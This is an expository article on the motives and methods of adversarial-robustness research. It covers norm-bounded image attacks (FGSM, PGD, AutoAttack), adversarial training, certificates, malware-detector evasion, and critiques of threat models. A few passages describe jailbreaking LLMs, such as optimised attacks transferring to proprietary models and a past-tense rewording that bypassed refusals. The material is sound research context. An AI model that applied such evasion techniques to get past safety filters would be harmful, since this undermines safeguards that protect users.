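# Why adversarial robustness is studied: security against attackers, or smoothness and generalisation

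## Small perturbations, and the reasons given for studying them

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine learning model to keep giving correct answers when someone deliberately alters its inputs. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which give a picture one label from a fixed list. Modern classifiers label ordinary pictures very accurately. But for almost any picture that an ordinary classifier gets right, someone with access to the model can compute a change, often too faint to see, that produces a wrong label. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. Strictly, the term covers any input built to make a model err, but in most of the literature it means a slightly changed copy of an input the model handles correctly.

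Researchers have spent more than a decade trying to build models that resist such changes, but they disagree about what the work is for. Some want to stop attackers. Others want to find rare failures, learn smoother functions that do better on new data, or find out how much machine perception differs from ours. The split dates from the start of the field in 2013, when two groups began studying the effect for unrelated reasons.

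### Two starting points

Spammers and malware writers have long reworked their messages and files to get past filters. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) asked how easily attackers could get past a filter that had learned its rules from data. They tested detectors of malicious PDF files, which counted how often each of about 100 keywords occurred in a file's structure and turned the counts into a score. An attacker can easily add a keyword but can't easily delete one without breaking the file, so the researchers allowed only additions and capped their total number. They then used the gradient of the score to find the changes that would lower it fastest, and brought the result back within the cap whenever it exceeded it.

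Adding five to ten keywords to each malicious file got almost all of them past a linear support vector machine, a classifier that adds up weighted counts. An attacker who couldn't see inside the trained classifier did nearly as well by querying it on 100 files and training a substitute on its outputs.

Neural networks looked much more robust in the same experiment, but only because the search stalled. Their score was almost flat over large regions, so the gradient was close to zero. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled the search towards regions full of legitimate files, many more files evaded detection. Throughout the field's history, researchers have repeatedly and wrongly treated a failed search as evidence of robustness.

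In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy and six co-authors (2013) investigated what image networks learn, not how attackers might exploit them. They used a general-purpose optimiser to search for very small changes to an image that would alter its label, and found them reliably. They called the altered images "adversarial examples". The same change often fooled a second network trained on a different part of the data, so the fault wasn't specific to one training run. Szegedy and colleagues were concerned about smoothness, because their results contradicted the common assumption that a point very close to a correctly classified image would get the same label.

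Both groups limited the size of the change, but for different reasons. Biggio's group used the limit to represent the attacker's effort, and the appearance of a malicious PDF didn't matter. For Szegedy's group, the errors were strange because the changes were so small. Later work mostly kept the small image changes and described them in terms of attack and defence.

### Threat models, norms and budgets

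That language includes the threat model, a statement of the attacker's goal, knowledge and permitted actions. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, discusses each. The attacker may want any wrong label or a particular one; a malware author, for example, wants malware labelled harmless and gains nothing when a harmless program is labelled malware. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, while a black-box attacker can at most send queries and read the answers. Carlini and colleagues advise assuming a white-box attacker, following the principle from cryptography that a system shouldn't depend on keeping its method secret. They ask for a threat model even from people with no interest in security, because without one no experiment could disprove a claim of robustness.

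The permitted actions are usually a matter of size. A digital image is a list of numbers, so a perturbation δ is a list of differences, and a norm measures how large that list is. Three norms do most of the work:

- The l_0 norm counts how many values changed, by whatever amount.
- The l_2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance: square every change, add the squares, take the root.
- The l_∞ norm is the largest change to any single value.

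The budget, ε, is the largest norm the attacker may use. A perturbation that stays within it is norm-bounded.

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers, normally rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The usual l_∞ limit is 8/255, so each number may move by about 3% of its range. If all 3,072 move that far, the l_2 norm of the change is √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. The usual l_2 limit for the same images is 0.5, less than a third of that, but it allows some changes that the l_∞ limit forbids, such as moving a single value halfway across its range.

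The idea behind a small budget is that no permitted change alters what the picture really shows, so any change of label is an error. With the budget fixed, robustness has an exact definition. Ordinary training tries to make the expected loss small, where the loss L is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. Adversarial risk replaces the loss at each input with the worst loss anywhere in the permitted ball around it:

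$$R_{\text{adv}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here θ denotes the model's parameters, x an input, y its correct label and 𝒟 the data distribution. The outer average is easy to estimate from a sample of test images. Researchers usually cannot compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so they approximate it with an attack.

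### How the attacks and adversarial training work

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy used linear models to derive an approximation that takes very little computation. Suppose a model multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who moves every value by ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, shifts the total by εmn, where m is the average magnitude of the weights. The l_∞ norm of the change is ε regardless of n, but the shift in the total grows with n. For a CIFAR-10 image with ε = 8/255, the shift is about 96m, or about 96 times the effect of moving a single value with an average-sized weight across its entire range.

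Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to it for the same trick to work. Their fast gradient sign method computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, keeps only the sign of each entry, and takes one step of size ε:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

With ε at 0.25, this single step made one network misclassify 89.4% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Random noise of the same size does far less damage, because the effects of its changes to individual pixels mostly cancel out.

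One step can miss, since the gradient changes along the way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and looks again after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack. For an l_∞ budget it runs like this:

1. Start from a random point in the ball around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
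3. Move every value by a small step α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. Bring any value that has drifted more than ε from the original back to the edge of the ball. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from step 2 a fixed number of times.

Mądry's group ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around single images. The runs ended at many different points, but with very similar losses. The group conjectured from this that an attacker who relies on gradients won't do much better than PGD, so a model that withstands PGD will also withstand other gradient-based attacks.

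Adversarial training is the defence that follows. It consists of choosing parameters that minimise the adversarial risk:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

In practice, one runs PGD on each image in a training batch against the current network, then updates the weights using the perturbed images and their correct labels. The attacks on the next batch are computed against the updated weights. To first order, this training is equivalent to adding a penalty on the size of the loss's gradient with respect to the input. Danskin's theorem justifies the weight update when the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds for real networks, and Mądry and colleagues justified the method by pointing out that the adversarial loss kept falling anyway.

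Their CIFAR-10 network trained on seven PGD steps per image, so each weight update took roughly eight times the usual computation. When large perturbations were allowed, networks trained only on the weaker one-step method learned to handle that method's particular outputs and had no resistance to PGD. Small networks trained against PGD ended up predicting the same class for every image.

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under the worst perturbation an attack finds within the budget. After adversarial training, Mądry's network had a clean accuracy of 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture after ordinary training. Its robust accuracy at 8/255 was 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

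### What a robust accuracy score means

Those last three figures describe the same network under different attacks. Finding an adversarial example proves that the model is vulnerable at that image, but when an attack finds none, either none exists or the attack was too weak. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal because the defender has to show that no attack works. They want anyone who proposes a defence to design new attacks specifically against it, because running existing attacks with default settings proves little.

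Many published defences had not met that standard. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced part of the problem to PGD's fixed step size and its use of cross-entropy, the usual loss. The gradient of cross-entropy shrinks towards zero when a network is extremely confident, and in one model nearly every entry was zero to the computer's precision. Dividing all of that model's class scores by a constant restored the gradient without changing any of the model's decisions, and PGD then gave a much lower and more accurate estimate of its robustness. Biggio's flat neural networks had the same problem with vanishing gradients.

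Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to avoid such accidents without manual tuning. It combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size; one maximises cross-entropy and the other a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary. The last, Square Attack, queries the model up to 5,000 times and uses no gradients, so flat gradients don't affect it. An image counts as robust only if all four fail. On more than 50 models from 35 papers, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop was more than ten percentage points. Croce and Hein offered it as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

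Work on certified robustness seeks certificates, which are proofs that no perturbation within a stated budget changes the model's prediction at a given input. The share of test images that are both correctly classified and certified is therefore a lower bound on true robust accuracy. One way to obtain a certificate is to bound the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of change in a function's output to change in its input. If no class score has a constant above K, a perturbation of size ε can narrow the gap between two scores by at most 2Kε. A model whose top score leads the next by a margin m therefore cannot change its answer for any perturbation smaller than m/(2K). Szegedy and colleagues had already pointed out that small enough constants would rule out adversarial examples. Another method, randomised smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of the input and takes a vote. The more lopsided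 the vote, the larger the radius within which the answer provably holds, up to a small chance of sampling error. Certified defences reduce accuracy, and in 2020 Croce and Hein judged that they could not yet compete with adversarial training at large budgets on CIFAR-10.

Researchers usually compare models on *RobustBench* (2020), a public leaderboard that ranks them by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench's four main tracks. The newest of these models is from 2024. ImageNet, in the last row, is a much larger collection of full-size photographs in a thousand classes.

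| Track | Budget | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l_∞ | 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% |
| CIFAR-10, l_2 | 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% |
| CIFAR-100, l_∞ | 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% |
| ImageNet, l_∞ | 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% |

The best CIFAR-10 entry at 8/255 in Bunzel's snapshot has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28% under AutoAttack. This is a large improvement on the 45.8% reported in 2017, which was measured with twenty steps of PGD, a weaker test. Even so, an attacker who can change each pixel value by about 3% still succeeds on a quarter of the images. On ImageNet, the ten most robust models average 77.94% clean accuracy, compared with 91.0% for the best ordinary classifier.

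Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, object to ranking models at a single budget, because two models' curves of robust accuracy against ε can cross, so the winner at 8/255 may lose at a slightly larger budget. When they moved ε away from the leaderboard's reference value, nearly every defence changed place. Under the l_2 norm, 17 of the CIFAR-10 models shifted by at least five positions, and under l_∞ all ten ImageNet models shifted by at least two. They also criticise the available benchmarks for leaving out sparse changes, which are large alterations to a few values, captured by the l_0 and l_1 norms (l_1 is the sum of the sizes of the changes), and AutoAttack for not showing how far its result is from the true worst case.

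Scionis and colleagues instead score each model over the whole curve, comparing its robustness at each budget with the best that any model in the pool shows at that budget. This seems a fairer way to rank models, but the curves still come from attacks, and a stronger attack outside their collection would lower the curves.

### The reasons

Carlini and colleagues list three common reasons for wanting a robust model, and argue that the way a model is tested should depend on the reason. Someone protecting a particular spam filter from outsiders who can't inspect it needs a different evaluation from someone testing how a self-driving car's vision performs in the worst case.

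Defence against an adversary is the obvious motive. People will attack a deployed system if they gain from its errors, and the guide's examples include malware that passes as harmless, indecent images that a content filter lets through, and advertisements that an ad-blocker takes for ordinary content. It also mentions the literature's favourite example, altered road signs that mislead a self-driving car, but adds in a footnote that real adversaries may have little financial motive for this attack. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm-bounded perturbations match real threats poorly, a complaint that Gilmer and colleagues had made at length in 2018. They defend using these perturbations as a first test, because a system that can't withstand tiny changes will almost certainly not withstand less restricted ones.

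Worst-case testing is useful even without an attacker, because it can find failures that random testing would miss. If a system fails once in a billion random situations, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure, so the system would almost certainly look identical to one that never fails. An optimiser that searches for failures might find one quickly. If a strong search finds none, chance is unlikely to produce one either, at least within the set of changes that the search covered.

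Carlini and colleagues also treat robustness as a measure of progress towards human abilities. Machines match or beat people on many benchmarks, yet perturbations that wouldn't trouble a human can reduce a model's accuracy to the level of guessing. To them this suggests that humans and machines make decisions in fundamentally different ways, which ordinary accuracy scores don't reveal. They acknowledge, though, that people who see an image only briefly also appear to be vulnerable to some adversarial examples.

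A fourth reason, smoothness and generalisation, predates the list but isn't on it. Goodfellow and colleagues observe that a digital image with 8 bits per value already discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the range. A classifier shouldn't react to differences that small, so training it not to react might improve its accuracy on ordinary images. On MNIST, adversarial training with the one-step method cut a network's error on unmodified test digits from 0.94% to 0.84%, and a larger network reached an average of 0.78%. The whole improvement amounts to about sixteen of the 10,000 test images, and the final figure was statistically indistinguishable from the best result by other methods. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, the accuracy of Mądry's network on unmodified images fell by eight percentage points.

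## The security case for norm-bounded robustness

Carlini and colleagues called the norm-bounded threat model "highly limited" but still recommended it. Four years later, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) made a fuller case for it in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* They began by noting that practitioners were deploying models vulnerable to adversarial examples, and that few used the certified defences researchers had built. They concluded that research on these defences was still worthwhile for security, mainly because small perturbations set a minimum standard and certificates can show whether a model meets it.

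### The minimal-requirement argument

A model that fails against tiny changes will also fail against an attacker with more freedom, though resisting tiny changes doesn't make a model secure. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, likewise describe norm-bounded robustness as necessary but not sufficient, and add that the problem remains largely unsolved after a decade of work. Mangal and colleagues doubt that larger models and more data will solve it by themselves. Adversarial examples are, almost by design, inputs that ordinary data collection doesn't find, and the largest classifiers were still vulnerable to them.

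The argument is valid under one condition. Let B be the ball of permitted perturbations around an input, and let A be all the inputs that a real attacker could submit instead and that would still serve the attacker's purpose. If A contains the whole of B, then

$$\max_{x'\in A} L(\theta,x',y)\;\ge\;\max_{x'\in B} L(\theta,x',y)$$

because extra options can't lower a maximum. Every adversarial example in the ball is then available to the real attacker too. Someone who uploads an image file to a content filter that reads the pixels unaltered is in roughly this position.

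The conclusion no longer follows if the ball contains inputs that the attacker can't produce. Biggio's PDF attacker could only add keywords, but a norm ball around the keyword counts also includes deletions. A detector that erred only when a certain keyword was removed would fail the norm-bounded test, yet this attacker couldn't exploit the fault. Carlini and colleagues note that most research assumes, often implicitly, that the attacker sets the model's input values directly. In malware detection and language modelling, attackers may find it hard to work out which file or text would produce the values they want. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that the threat model can be both too weak, because it excludes large changes that attackers could make, and too strong, because it assumes control over the input that they may not have.

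An attacker needs only one reachable failure, so the conclusion can still be true when A and B only overlap. But whether it is true then depends on the particular model and attacker, and has to be checked for each case. Carlini and colleagues qualified their version of the argument with "almost certainly", which is the strongest claim it supports.

Even if security requires norm-bounded robustness, that is no reason to expect that more of it will make a system more secure. Raising robust accuracy at 8/255 from 50% to 75% may not hinder an attacker who can just as easily make larger changes. Mangal and colleagues answer that the methods carry over to other kinds of change. The set of all rotated copies of an image isn't a norm ball, for example, but one can describe each copy by its angle and bound the angle instead. They also cite findings that norm-bounded training improves resistance to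 other changes, a claim that has to be tested by experiment.

### Claims that an experiment can refute

A claim that a defence is "robust", with no limit on the attacker, is either impossible to test or trivially false, since the attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. A budget makes the claim testable by limiting how much the attacker can change the input. If a defence's designers claim that it resists l_2 changes of up to 1.5, Carlini and colleagues require anyone who says they have broken it to stay within 1.5. An adversarial example outside that limit may show that the defence is of little practical use, but it doesn't refute the claim.

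Mangal and colleagues argue that nobody can define "any change that preserves the meaning of the picture" in a form that a proof could use, though it would be a more natural limit on the attacker. One could train a second network to judge whether two images show the same thing, but an attacker might fool both networks at once, and any certificate would inherit the second network's mistakes. A norm is a crude measure of similarity, but anyone can compute it and get the same answer.

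Precise limits also help to catch faulty experiments. An attack on an image classifier should always succeed with an unlimited budget, so if a defence appears to survive such an attack, the evaluation is broken. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, point out that this check doesn't carry over to large language models (LLMs). Researchers usually put no limit on the text an attacker can give an LLM, yet automated searches often fail even against undefended models, while people succeed by hand.

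The outcome of an attack on an LLM is also harder to score. The attacker typically tries to make the model produce harmful content that its developers trained it to refuse. Harm has no formal definition, so researchers often ask another LLM to judge the answers, and Schwinn and colleagues cite evidence that such judges are often only slightly better than guessing. They propose that some research use simpler targets. One option is to test whether an attack can make a model use slurs, which are much easier to detect than harm in general. Another is to train a model to withhold a key unless it receives a particular hidden input. Researchers then know that a successful input exists, so they can't mistake a failed search for evidence of robustness.

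Rando and colleagues go further and argue that if researchers can't make progress on carefully scoped, formal problems, they have little hope with vaguer ones. That doesn't quite follow, because the vaguer problem may be easier in some respects. Schwinn and colleagues, listing objections to their own view, note that filters on an LLM's inputs and outputs have performed strongly in tests, whereas early detectors of small image perturbations mostly failed. They also concede that simplified targets can mislead researchers. Image defences that did well against norm-bounded attacks have failed against colour changes, weather and adversarial patches. Putting a harmful request into the past tense got it past most leading LLMs, and people found that trick after automated attacks had missed it.

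Rando and colleagues distinguish research on real vulnerabilities from research that aims at scientific understanding, and ask researchers to say which they are doing. Measurability is a good reason to study norm-bounded robustness for scientific understanding. But this robustness protects a deployed system only if the norm also describes what the system's attackers can do.

### Why defenders assume that the attacker knows the model

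White-box testing assumes that the attacker has the model's weights, even though few outsiders do, because a single leak would expose a defence that relies on secrecy. It follows Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule in cryptography dating from 1883 that security should not depend on keeping the method secret.

The principle allows small secrets. Carlini and colleagues ask that a secret be easy to replace after a leak and impossible to extract by querying the system. An encryption key meets both conditions, and so does random noise that the defender draws afresh for every input. A fixed random vector added to all of a network's outputs doesn't, because an attacker can find it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

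Hiding a model's weights gives weak protection because an adversarial example computed on one model often fools another, as Szegedy's and Biggio's groups both found in their first experiments. Hiding the gradient doesn't help much either. Carlini and colleagues cite work from 2017 in which attackers bypassed masked gradients using only a model's responses to queries.

The same thing happened with LLMs in 2023. Schwinn and colleagues recount that researchers optimised attacks on open models and found that these attacks also worked on the largest proprietary ones. Some providers soon updated their models to resist the attacks, but outsiders couldn't tell whether the providers had repaired the weakness or only blocked the known attacks.

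Attacks don't always transfer between models, so secrecy can still slow an attacker down. Rando and colleagues accept that obscurity and layers of safeguards have protected users from harmful content, but object that these measures also prevent independent researchers from testing the system properly. A model that withstands every white-box attack also withstands attackers who know less, but one that withstands less informed attackers may still fail against a white-box attack.

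### Certificates and the cycle of broken defences

Even white-box testing covers only the attacks somebody has thought of. Schwinn and colleagues count more than 50 defences from leading machine learning venues that later attacks bypassed. Mangal and colleagues see certificates as the way to end this cycle of defences and attacks, because a proof about every perturbation in the ball also covers attacks nobody has invented yet.

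A certificate concerns a single input, so they state what it implies for a model's accuracy as a whole. Verified robust accuracy (VRA) is the share of inputs that the model F classifies correctly and with a certificate at budget ε. Let 𝒟 be the distribution of unaltered inputs, and let 𝒟′ be any distribution that results when an attacker changes each of them by at most ε. Then

$$\mathrm{VRA}(F,\mathcal{D})\;\le\;\mathrm{Acc}(F,\mathcal{D}')$$

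where Acc is ordinary accuracy. (Mangal and colleagues print a strict inequality, but their proof establishes this one.) The proof is short. If the model is right about an input and has a certificate there, no permitted change alters its answer. If the true label doesn't change either, the answer is still right. Every input that counts towards VRA therefore counts towards accuracy under attack.

The theorem assumes that the true label stays the same everywhere within ε of a natural input, which requires inputs with different labels to be at least 2ε apart. It also concerns the whole distribution, while researchers measure VRA on a sample. With 10,000 independent test images, Hoeffding's inequality gives 95% confidence that the true VRA is at most about 1.2 percentage points below the measured one. The theorem also implicitly assumes that the attacker starts from ordinary inputs. A spammer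 who can choose which picture to alter will choose one for which the model has no certificate, so the average VRA offers little assurance against such an attack.

A deployed model can also use certificates to decide whether to answer, abstaining when it cannot certify the input it has received. If an attacker has moved an image by at most ε, the original lies within ε of the altered copy, so a certificate for the copy proves that the model would have given the original the same label. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, point out that the certificate must cover the reverse of the attacker's move, so if attackers can insert words into a text, the defender has to certify against deletions.

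Such a check has to be fast. Randomised smoothing takes about 2,000 runs of the model per image. Zargarbashi and colleagues cut the certification step to one run, but their guarantee then limits the average rate of wrong approvals and no longer covers each input separately. Mangal and colleagues prefer networks with a known Lipschitz constant, which yield a certificate from one run. These networks used to be small, but *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled them to between one and two billion parameters on ImageNet and improved certified accuracy by up to 8% at an l_2 radius of 1.

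### What a certificate leaves open

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, object that papers usually misdescribe the certified radius as a safe distance to the nearest adversarial example. That description assumes a clean, correctly labelled input, which a deployed system can't verify. The radius is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest input that the model classifies differently. If the original input is already adversarial, the model may classify that nearest input correctly, and the certificate then applies to a wrong answer.

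Their extreme example is a classifier that certifies everything but is useless, because it gives every input the same class with a score of 0.75. Brau, Piras and colleagues favour Lipschitz networks, but in *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) they agree that a certificate establishes that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. *Breaking certified defenses* (2020) had already introduced an attack that exploits this gap by making a certified network mislabel a natural-looking image and issue a certificate for the wrong label.

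This doesn't contradict Mangal's guarantee. If an altered image has a valid certificate of radius r, and the model gave the original a different label, then the original must be more than r away. So either the attacker exceeded the budget ε, or the system accepted a certificate with a radius smaller than ε. As Cullen and colleagues concede, a system that requires a radius of at least ε is safe from label changes by attackers who stay within ε. But the received image doesn't show how far it has been changed, so the system can't use a certificate to distinguish a clean input from one that an attacker has changed by more than ε.

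These budgets are small. Mangal and colleagues measure progress at an l_2 radius of 36/255, or about 0.14. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, a change of that size moves each value by less than one step of an 8-bit scale. Converting the guarantee to another norm weakens it further. Under Cullen and colleagues' conversion, an l_2 certificate of 0.5 on a CIFAR-10 image rules out l_∞ attacks only up to 0.5/√3072, or about 2.3/255, well below the usual 8/255.

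Certificates can help an attacker, because they show how far a search can jump without passing over an adversarial example. In *Et Tu Certifications* (2023), Cullen and colleagues used this in an attack that found the smallest adversarial example 74% more often than comparable attacks did. They would therefore show certificates only to trusted users, although an attacker who has the model can generally compute them. An attacker can also make the system useless by causing it to abstain, without changing any labels.

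The proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) describes an artificial classifier that smoothing certifies at radius 3 on each of the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, although each image has an adversarial example within distance 1.

Cullen and colleagues accept that partial protection is better than none, but they expect the word "guarantee" to make people neglect other safeguards, and they warn of "security theater". They support this prediction with an analogy to privacy guarantees that came to be used as advertising, and offer no data on people who use certified models.

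## The objection that real attackers are not norm-bounded

Certificates and white-box tests both assume that perturbations stay inside the norm ball. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for real attackers who would have to stay inside it and found no convincing example. Ian Goodfellow, one of the five researchers, had helped introduce the fast gradient sign method four years earlier. He disagreed with his co-authors on one important point.

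"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" (Gilmer et al., 2018) calls the usual set-up the "standard rules". Under these rules, the attacker receives an input drawn at random from ordinary data and may make only a norm-bounded change to it. The paper counts well over fifty papers on defences that followed these rules, and criticises only those that claimed to improve security. It does not object to studying small perturbations to understand generalisation or biological vision, or to older work on spam, malware and network intrusion that modelled attackers more realistically.

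### Five kinds of attacker

Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by how freely they can choose what the model sees. Their five classes run from the most restricted attacker to the least:

- Indistinguishable perturbation: the attacker has to work with a given input, and nobody may be able to tell the altered copy from the original.
- Content-preserving perturbation: the input is again given, but the attacker can change it visibly as long as it still shows the same thing. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get it past a copyright filter. The viewers are on the pirate's side and will put up with odd cropping or a filmed television screen.
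- Non-suspicious input: the attacker can submit anything that a person would take for genuine. A television advertisement, for example, might carry a hidden command that makes a voice assistant unlock a door.
- Content-constrained input: the attacker can submit anything that carries a certain payload. A spammer can write any message that still advertises the product.
- Unconstrained input: anything goes. A thief who wants to unlock a stolen phone can show its face-recognition camera whatever might work.

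The standard rules come closest to the first class, in which the attacker's change must be invisible. This is the only class for which Gilmer and colleagues found no compelling example. Stealth often helps an attacker by making the attack easier to deny or slower to detect. But an attacker who can't succeed with an invisible change can try a visible one or start from a different input.

A failed search for examples doesn't prove that none exist. Gilmer and colleagues describe their scenarios as sketches, don't claim to know the systems fully, and accept that someone may still find a realistic case for the standard rules. They demand that anyone who studies a set of rules for security reasons name at least one real system to which the rules apply.

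The order in which attackers and defenders move also matters. If attackers choose a method first, the defender can collect examples of it and train a model to recognise them. Spam filtering involves many rounds of this. Under the standard rules, the defender usually moves first and only once, so one fixed model has to withstand every attack later designed against it. Gilmer and colleagues suspect that stating the order of play more clearly would have prevented some broken defences, because several methods for detecting adversarial examples failed once attackers could respond to them.

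### The stop sign and other motivating examples

Papers on defences often mention an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign so that self-driving cars fail to recognise it. But someone who wanted cars to crash at a junction would not need to be subtle. They could cover the sign with a picture of another sign, put a bag over it or knock it down.

Knocking over a stop sign is a better attack in almost every respect than altering it to fool a classifier. It takes no knowledge of machine learning, while a subtle adversarial sign takes considerable expertise and may not transfer to the model in the car. It also works in any light, from any angle and at any camera resolution. A fallen sign is conspicuous and someone will eventually put it back up, so a patient attacker might prefer a change that nobody notices. But the alterations to the best-known adversarial stop signs are easy to see.

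Carmakers also have to deal with missing and misleading signs. Wind blows signs over, some junctions lack the sign they should have, and pedestrians wear T-shirts with road signs printed on them. The control system needs to cope with such errors whether or not they are deliberate. Gilmer and colleagues therefore doubt that a car is better off with a classifier that resists imperceptible changes but recognises fewer unaltered signs.

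Their other cases depend on whether a person checks the result. Someone impersonating another person to enter a guarded building could wear patterned glasses that fool the face-recognition system, but a good prosthetic disguise would also fool the guard. A driver might design a number plate that cameras misread, but a person might then review the photograph, so a spray that makes the plate unreadable to people as well would be more useful. If nobody checks, the attacker has little reason to keep the change small.

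Malware detectors face real attackers with money at stake, but the standard rules describe those attackers badly. Under these rules, an attacker starts from a random malicious file and can change only a limited number of the features the detector uses. Real malware authors write their own programs and can rework them in any way that leaves the harmful function intact.

### Why l_p distance is a poor guide to what people see

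Even if an attacker had to make invisible changes, a norm ball wouldn't contain all of them. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of moving a whole image sideways by one pixel. A viewer would hardly notice, but for most images the change is large in any l_p norm. Where a black area meets a white one, the shift changes the pixels along the edge by their full range, so the l_∞ distance is 1, about 32 times the usual budget of 8/255.

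A larger ε doesn't solve the problem, because images at the same l_2 distance from an original can look almost identical to it or obviously different. A ball large enough to include the one-pixel shift therefore also includes changes that anyone would see. Whether a person notices a change also depends on how long they look and whether they have a reason to look closely, and a norm measures neither.

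A small l_p distance is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-Norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, tested whether it is sufficient by running online user studies with MNIST and CIFAR-10 images whose perturbations were smaller than the limits in common use. Participants often judged that the original and the altered copy showed different digits or objects.

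Each half of this result causes a different problem for a defender. If harmless-looking changes lie outside the ball, attackers can still use them against a model that scores perfectly inside it. If the true label changes inside the ball, the assumption behind Mangal's guarantee is false, and a model that gives the same answer throughout the ball is wrong on some inputs. The second problem depends on the dataset and the budget, and is far less likely at the very small radii that certified defences use than at the largest budgets on MNIST.

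### A leading defence meets visible changes

Gilmer and colleagues tried a content-preserving attack on Mądry's adversarially trained network, the best available defence for MNIST. The network resists l_∞ changes of up to 0.3, and many researchers had failed to break it within this limit. The attack stood in for a more serious one, in which someone tries to get humiliating pictures of a particular person past a social network's filter. Those pictures must still show the person, but they don't have to look untouched. Similarly, the MNIST digit only had to remain clearly readable.

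They first marked out the digit in each image as every pixel brighter than 0.7 and every pixel within two steps of such a pixel. The attack could change all other pixels by any amount. It reduced the network's accuracy to 0%.

A second attack drew a straight line across the image at a random angle. It tried one line after another, using no information about the network's weights, architecture or training data, and needed a median of six queries to find an error.

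Nobody had claimed that the network would resist such changes, and Gilmer and colleagues call the result unsurprising. An MNIST digit's empty background also gives this sort of attacker more room than a photograph would. Still, the result shows that a good score under the standard rules can mean little for a nearby problem. The network had met the minimum standard that Mangal and colleagues later defended, yet an attacker with no expertise could fool it in a few tries. Enlarging the norm ball wouldn't have helped much, because one big enough to cover the background changes would also contain images of other digits.

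### The test set attack

An attacker can also submit ordinary, unperturbed inputs until the model gets one wrong, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. Any model with some error on its test set is vulnerable, and every defence they surveyed had some test error.

People with no apparent training in machine learning had also fooled *Not Hotdog*, a phone app that decides whether a photograph shows a hot dog. The pictures they posted included a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund dressed as a hot dog. Some were staged, but others were ordinary photographs.

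Many defences increase a model's error on unmodified inputs, which makes the test set attack easier. Mądry's CIFAR-10 network misclassifies 12.7% of unmodified images, against 4.8% without the defence. If each image is an independent draw, an attacker needs on average 1/r attempts to find a mistake, where r is the error rate, so about 8 attempts against the defended network and about 21 against the undefended one. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that one should assume higher error on unmodified inputs makes a system less secure, unless a defence's designers can show otherwise.

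The inference depends on what attackers can do. If they can compute perturbations but must start from a particular image, the defended network is much harder to fool, because far fewer images have an adversarial example within the allowed distance. If they can choose any image and only want to cause some error, the undefended network is slightly harder to fool. Gilmer and colleagues also offer the more general intuition that a classifier should be easier to attack if it makes mistakes over a larger volume of possible inputs. They had earlier proved that, for one artificial dataset, even a very small error rate implies adversarial examples near most inputs.

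### Goodfellow's dissent

Goodfellow didn't accept the argument about volume, and his objection appears in the paper under his name. He argues that in most cases the volume of errors is irrelevant to security, which depends on whether an attacker can find errors easily and repeat them, and on whether different models share them. If models share errors, an attacker can prepare the attack on a substitute model.

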